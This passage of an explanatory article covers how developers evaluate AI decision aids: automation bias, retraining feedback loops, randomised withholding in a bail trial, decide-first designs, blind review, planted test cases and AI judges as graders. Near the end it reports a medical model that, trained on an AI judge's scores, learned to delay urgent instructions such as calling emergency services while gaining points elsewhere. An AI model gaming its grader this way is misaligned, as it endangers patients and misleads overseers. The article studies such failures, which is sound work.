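In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for the system's influence made choices less alike and more valuable. The simulation did not allow users to leave or change their tastes, as real users can. Live tests rarely measure whether choices are becoming more alike. Those that Stoecker and colleagues reviewed mostly measured performance, such as click rates, which can rise even while everyone is clicking on the same few things.

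### Better updates that make the team worse

A retrained model can be more accurate and still lead to worse decisions, because its users have adapted to the old one. For example, a model might make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, all of them about patients with kidney disease. Its users have learned to check those cases and catch 95 of the errors, so five wrong decisions remain. An update cuts the errors to 60, but only 20 concern kidney patients, and the other 40 are in cases that users no longer check. Users catch 19 of the 20 and none of the 40, which leaves 41 wrong decisions. Those 41 then enter the next round of training data as the users' own judgements.

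Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, criticise developers for judging updates only by overall performance, which hides new errors of this kind. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) proposes a measure that reveals them in models that rank patients by risk. The measure uses pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who didn't. It is the share of the old model's correctly ranked pairs that the new model also ranks correctly.

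Their worked example has 30 such pairs. The old model ranks 26 correctly and the new one 28, but the new model gets one of the original 26 wrong, so compatibility is 25/26, or 96%. The two models' accuracies determine only the minimum compatibility. If the old model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and the new one 85%, compatibility could be as low as (0.80 + 0.85 − 1)/0.80, or 81%.

The researchers then added a penalty for breaking correct rankings when training a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They compared the resulting model with the best of 150 ordinary updates, repeating the comparison on 40 different splits of the data. In one setting, compatibility, the share of previously correct pairs that stayed correct after the update, rose from 94.7% to 96.6%. The AUC was 0.009 lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Putting more weight on compatibility often reduced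 accuracy further.

This measure treats every correctly ranked pair as equally important, so a developer still has to decide which old behaviour is worth preserving. A doctor may never notice most of the pairs that an update stops ranking correctly, but may rely heavily on a few of them. Ötles and colleagues didn't test the updates with clinicians, so they can't say what level of compatibility is good enough, or whether a gain of two percentage points would prevent any wrong decisions.

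## Obtaining judgements that the advice has not influenced

Many of the problems described so far arise because developers judge the advice by the decisions of people who had already seen it. Developers can instead use independent labels, which are judgements or outcomes that establish what was correct and that the advice did not influence. These labels cost far more than logged clicks, so most developers can afford them for only a small share of cases, but that can be enough to show how far to trust the rest of the log.

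### Withholding advice at random

The most direct way to learn what people would do without the advice is to withhold it sometimes. In a randomly chosen share of cases, the software records its recommendation but doesn't display it. The developer then compares how often people's decisions match the hidden recommendations with how often they match the displayed ones.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise to return. Court staff used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores, to produce a recommendation for every case. They gave the judge the PSA printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned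 the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not steer cases into either group.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the printout and 69.9% without it, so the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. An ordinary log has no hidden recommendations, so it would have shown only the 75.5% agreement, which makes the PSA look more influential than it was.

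Withholding the advice also shows which mistakes come from it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers answered questions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made the same mistakes significantly more often than people who saw none.

The withheld cases are good training data too, because people could not have copied the adviser's answers. In the earlier retraining example, an adviser whose users checked little kept most of its errors after three rounds. A model trained only on withheld cases would reach the error rate of people working alone, 5% in that example, in a single round. Collecting enough of these cases could take the developer months.

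Withholding useful advice exposes the people whose cases go without it to more wrong decisions. If users decide correctly 88% of the time with the advice and 80% without it, withholding it in 5% of 10,000 monthly cases causes about 40 extra wrong decisions a month. That may be acceptable for film suggestions, but it is hard to defend for warnings about dangerous drugs.

Hiding a warning can still influence a doctor who is used to alerts, because the doctor may take its absence as a sign that the prescription is safe. The software can avoid this by stating that it offers no advice on the case. People who have used a system for months may also have lost some skill, which makes their unaided decisions worse labels than they once were.

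Showing a person the advice in some cases can also change how they decide cases without it. Imai and colleagues tested for this in the bail trial and found no evidence of it. Wang and Baiocchi point out that Imai and colleagues acknowledged the test may have been too weak to detect it. A staggered trial deals with the problem better but needs more people.

### Asking for a decision first

Software can ask a person for a decision before showing the advice, then let them revise their decision. Each case then has both an unaided decision and a final one. If people err in 5% of their first decisions, a first decision that matches the advice is 19 times as likely when the advice is correct as when it is wrong. This ratio does not depend on how often people would have accepted the advice without checking it. The developer can train on the first decision and compare it with the second to see what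 the advice changed.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's assessments alongside the image, and the others recorded their own first. Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers when it disagreed. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its assessments straight away did only marginally better than those who decided first, because they also followed its mistakes.

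Deciding first didn't take any longer, which surprised the researchers. But radiologists who decided first rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Those who saw the AI's assessments immediately were more likely to feel that it made them faster and more confident. The correct answers came from a majority vote of 10 to 13 other radiologists. Some of the AI's mistakes may be debatable, because the images were chosen partly because experts disagreed about them.

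*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three designs meant to make people think: deciding before seeing the advice, a 30-second wait, and advice that appeared only on request. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI got the ingredient wrong in a quarter of cases. The table combines the three designs, which did not differ significantly from each other.

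| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs that prompt thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People using the new designs caught more of the AI's errors but weren't more accurate overall, so they must have been less accurate when the AI was right. The published averages imply that accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. Participants found the new designs more complex, but their trust in the system and their liking for it did not fall significantly. The exception was people who enjoy demanding mental work, who benefited most from the new designs but trusted and liked them less than the simpler version.

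In 90% of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), participants made a decision before seeing the advice. Most products show the advice immediately, so these studies may understate how readily people defer to it in ordinary use.

If people must make a first decision before seeing the advice in every case, they may start entering quick guesses because they know the advice is coming. A developer who mainly wants labels could ask for a first decision in a random 5% of cases and show the advice first in the rest. This also does less harm to the product's popularity.

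### Blind review of accepted cases

Reviewers can supply labels without changing anything for users. The developer draws a random sample of accepted cases, hides both the advice and the original decision, and asks qualified people to decide each case from the same information. Hiding the advice matters because reviewers who see it may follow it even when it is wrong. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

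Suppose reviewers examine 400 accepted cases and find that the advice was wrong in 40, or 10%. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 7% to 13%. Halving its width would take 1,600 cases in total. If the reviewers found no errors in 400 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%.

Reviewing only the overrides, where somebody has already objected to the advice, can miss most of an adviser's errors. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and people accept 95% of its advice without checking and misjudge 5% of the cases they do check. They would override about 70 recommendations, of which about 48 were wrong. Reviewing every override would find those 48 errors but miss the other 952, which people accepted. A random sample of 400 accepted cases would contain about 38 of the missed errors, enough to estimate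 how common they are.

Reviewing a sample of overrides as well lets the developer estimate r, the share of advice that people accept unchecked. In the earlier model,

r = P(accept if right) + P(accept if wrong) − 1

In this example, people accept 99.75% of the right advice and 95.25% of the wrong advice, which gives r = 0.95. The formula assumes that the advice doesn't sway people who check it. If it does, the estimate of r will be too high, but it is still a useful warning that acceptances contain little information.

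Reviewers make mistakes too, and these distort the measured error rate proportionally more when the advice is rarely wrong. Suppose they wrongly fault 2% of correct recommendations and miss 10% of wrong ones. A true error rate of 10% would then be measured as 10.8%, but a true rate of 1% would be measured as 2.9%. A second reviewer helps, as in the studies of overridden alerts, but if each review takes ten minutes, two reviewers would need about 133 hours in total for 400 cases.

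Even experts can disagree about what counts as an error. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe three academic urologists who applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Blinding reviewers to the doctor's choice of treatment can also fail, because the rest of the patient's chart often reveals it.

### Inserting cases with known answers

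A developer can also mix in cases where the right answer is already known and the advice is deliberately wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses four measures for such cases:

| | The person follows the advice | The person overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| The advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

An ordinary log shows whether people accepted or overrode the advice, but not whether the advice was right. If the developer plants cases with known answers, they can measure how often people accept wrong advice without waiting for outcomes or paying for reviews. Anthropic tested permission prompts this way by swapping in clearly dangerous commands. Planted cases don't provide labels for other cases, but the developer can use them to judge how much weight an acceptance deserves.

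Planted errors work better for assessing groups than individuals. If someone accepts 10 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for that person's true rate runs from about 28% to 72%, so the developer can't tell whether this user is careful. Planting hundreds of errors per person would narrow the interval but waste a lot of time. Users who discovered the practice might also check advice more. That could be welcome, but the test would no longer show how they treat ordinary advice.

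The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. In Beck and colleagues' study, online workers caught most spelling errors but missed most errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. A developer who planted only spelling errors would greatly overestimate how well people check.

In medicine, planting wrong advice about a real patient is dangerous, because a doctor might follow it before anyone steps in. A hospital could use old cases in a training session instead, but doctors may behave differently when they know that no patient is at risk or that someone is watching. Field evidence on planted cases in clinical work would help settle how much this matters.

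### Why accepted and overridden cases can't simply be compared

Outcomes can reveal mistakes that users and reviewers share. However, comparing outcomes after people accepted the advice with outcomes after they overrode it usually gives the wrong answer, because people override when the case is unusual.

Suppose a system recommends a drug for 800 robust patients and 200 frail ones, and the drug lowers everyone's risk of a complication by 5 percentage points. Doctors accept the recommendation for 90% of the robust patients but only 20% of the frail ones.

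| | Risk with the drug | Risk without it | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust patients | 5% | 10% | 720 | 80 |
| Frail patients | 30% | 35% | 40 | 160 |
| Complications | | | 48 of 760 (6.3%) | 64 of 240 (26.7%) |

The drug seems to lower the risk by about 20 points, four times its real effect, because most of the overridden patients were frail. If the doctors had overridden mostly for robust patients, the drug could have looked harmful. If the record includes frailty, the developer can compare equally frail patients. Often it doesn't, because doctors override for reasons they don't enter in the chart. Singh and colleagues report that early work in their own clinical deployment attributed outcomes to actions in ways that a proper causal review would have rejected.

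Some outcomes become known whatever people decide. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) tested twelve models at Stanford that, when a doctor ordered a laboratory test, predicted whether the result would be abnormal. Nobody saw the predictions, and software later matched each one to the actual result. All twelve models did worse over the five-week trial than they had on old records. For sodium tests, the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.71. A silent trial like this gives labels that the predictions haven't influenced, but only for tests that doctors chose to order, and it can't show whether the predictions would improve anyone's decisions.

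### Comparing the judge, the algorithm and both together

Randomly withholding advice makes outcomes comparable, because chance decides which cases get it. The developer compares outcomes in all the cases where the system showed its advice, whether accepted or overridden, with outcomes in all the cases where it didn't.

In the bail trial, the judge can mistakenly give a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, or impose cash bail on someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. The court can observe only the first mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the groups on the second by using the reasoning that D'Amour applied to loans. If more people in one group receive signature bonds and commit no new crime than in the other, the judge must have imposed unnecessary bail on correspondingly fewer people in that group.

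The calculation is simple enough to do with the counts that Imai and colleagues published.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The first kind of mistake fell by 1.1 percentage points. Signature bonds for people who stayed out of trouble rose by 0.7 points, so unnecessary bail fell by the same amount. In total, wrong decisions fell by 1.7 points. But the 95% interval runs from about 9 points fewer to 5.5 points more, so the PSA may have made no difference or done harm. A more refined analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, with slightly updated data, also found no significant improvement.

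No court used the PSA alone to decide cases, so its own performance is harder to estimate. Of the 943 cases without the printout, Ben-Michael and colleagues count 195 where the judge gave a signature bond and the PSA would have recommended cash bail, and 89 where the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA would have recommended a signature bond. Suppose 130 of the 195 defendants stayed out of trouble. Following the PSA would have meant unnecessary bail for all 130. Anywhere from none to all of the judge's 89 bail decisions might also have been unnecessary. Following the PSA alone would therefore have led to between 41 and 130 more unnecessary bail decisions than the judge made. This range narrows as the judge and the algorithm agree more often.

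Using the real outcomes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge, with no significant difference in the other kind of mistake. The language model Llama 3, given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge. The best system depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new crimes, the evidence favoured the judge over the PSA if unnecessary bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a crime. Below that, the evidence was ambiguous, and no weighting they tried favoured the PSA.

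Angelova and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the judges in another city. The places, algorithms and methods all differed, so a developer can't use either result to decide whose judgement to trust elsewhere. The Dane County trial has the stronger design because it didn't need to assume anything about more lenient judges. But its results are interim, come from one county, and cover about 40% of the enrolled cases.

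The trial's definition of a correct decision is also narrow, since it depends only on what a defendant would do after a signature bond. If someone would commit a crime even after paying cash bail, the bail counts as correct although it prevented nothing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes scores that account for what would happen under each possible decision. Applying these scores to the same trial substantially changed the conclusions about which decisions were best.

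The main drawback of outcome trials is the number of cases they need. Advice can improve outcomes only where it changes a decision, and in Dane County agreement between decisions and advice rose in only about one case in 18. A trial would need about 29,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of a bad outcome from 25% to 24%. Few hospitals could run a trial that large for every model update, so outcome trials suit major changes better than monthly retraining.

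### AI judges as substitutes for reviewers

Developers increasingly use another AI model as the reviewer. This AI judge grades a system's output against written criteria, and it can grade every case rather than a few hundred. This is attractive in medicine, where one company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. The judge also doesn't need to see what the user decided, so users who accept advice without examining it can't directly bias its verdicts.

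But a judge can have blind spots of its own. Abou Mrad and colleagues, whose paper appeared in November 2026, collect a number of examples:

- Across eight designs, AI judges were little better than chance at telling an intact clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. They detected added or altered facts well.
- In a test of a decision-support system for children's medicine, judges asked for a simple pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.
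- Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

A high rate of agreement with clinicians can hide such failures. In the paper's constructed example, a judge agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes. The other 10 are five unsafe notes that it misses and five false alarms. If 50 of the 100 notes are unsafe, the judge catches 45 of them, but if only five are unsafe, it catches none.

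Using several models as judges doesn't reliably help. In the test on children's medicine, panels of models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge, and the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. Models that share training data may well share mistakes, possibly including the adviser's.

The risk grows when developers train the adviser on the judge's scores, because the adviser then learns to do whatever the judge rewards, much as it would learn to please users. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a medical model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and regained the lost points by adding other advice. Judged by physicians' criteria, its answers were less appropriate than those of the model without this training. A team runs the same risk without training a model if it tries many prompts and keeps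 the one that scores best.

Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians to review a random sample of the outputs a judge passes, without seeing its verdicts. If a judge passes 9,500 of 10,000 outputs and clinicians find errors in 5% of the sample, the judge has missed about 475 wrong outputs, which could easily be more than it caught. Abou Mrad and colleagues also want independent assessors to compare each new version with the old one on cases that nobody used during development. Once developers start revising the system in response to those results, the cases are no longer independent.

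These demands are reasonable, though nobody has tested whether hospitals and companies can meet them. The paper is an opinion piece, and 19 of its 66 references are preprints, but its case against relying on AI judges alone is still fairly strong. It cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, and in 13 of them no human expert checked the judge.

### What the EU and US rules require

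The EU's AI Act covers both automation bias and feedback loops, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many medical devices and some systems used in hiring and by courts. Film recommenders and code completion tools generally fall outside that class.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. Under Article 15, developers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against such feedback loops. This wording applies more clearly to systems that update themselves than to systems that a developer retrains and releases as a new version, although both have the same feedback loop. Neither article prescribes a particular test, such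 as an audit of accepted cases.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current consolidated text before relying on the original dates.

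The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get planned changes, including retraining, approved in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes, how it will test them and what effects they could have. It can then release changes that follow the plan without a new application. The FDA's 2025 guidance on these plans is in use but not legally binding, and makers don't have to submit a plan.

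According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the guidance calls for test data kept separate from development and a justified standard for what counts as correct. A log of acceptances would be hard to defend as that standard because the advice influenced the decisions it records. The guidance sets no thresholds for AI judges. A 2026 FDA discussion paper extends the expectation of independence to AI models that settle disputed labels, but it doesn't specify what evidence a maker needs when it has used an AI judge's scores to select a change.

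### Which remedy suits which failure

| Failure | How to detect it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| People accept advice unchecked | Known-answer cases; blind review of accepted cases | Ask for a decision first |
| The advice sways people who do check | Random withholding | Ask for a decision first; train on the first decisions |
| Hidden advice gets no feedback | Records of what the system hid, and how often | Randomised exploration, with propensity weighting |
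| People override correct advice because it is hard to carry out | Blind review of overrides; override rates by experience | Capability weighting; support for users |
| Training makes wrong advice more convincing | Blind comparison of old and new versions on unused cases | Rewards based on independent labels |
| People's habits change with use | Staggered trials; repeated known-answer cases | Fewer and more relevant recommendations |
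| Retraining copies the old model's errors | Blind review of the training labels | Train on withheld cases or first decisions |
| Successful treatment hides the original risk | Outcomes in withheld cases, where withholding is safe | Records of which cases the advice affected |
| Users and reviewers share a mistake | Outcomes in a randomised trial | Labels based on outcomes |
| An AI judge misses a type of error | Blind human review of outputs it passed | Criteria that cover the missing type; human labels |
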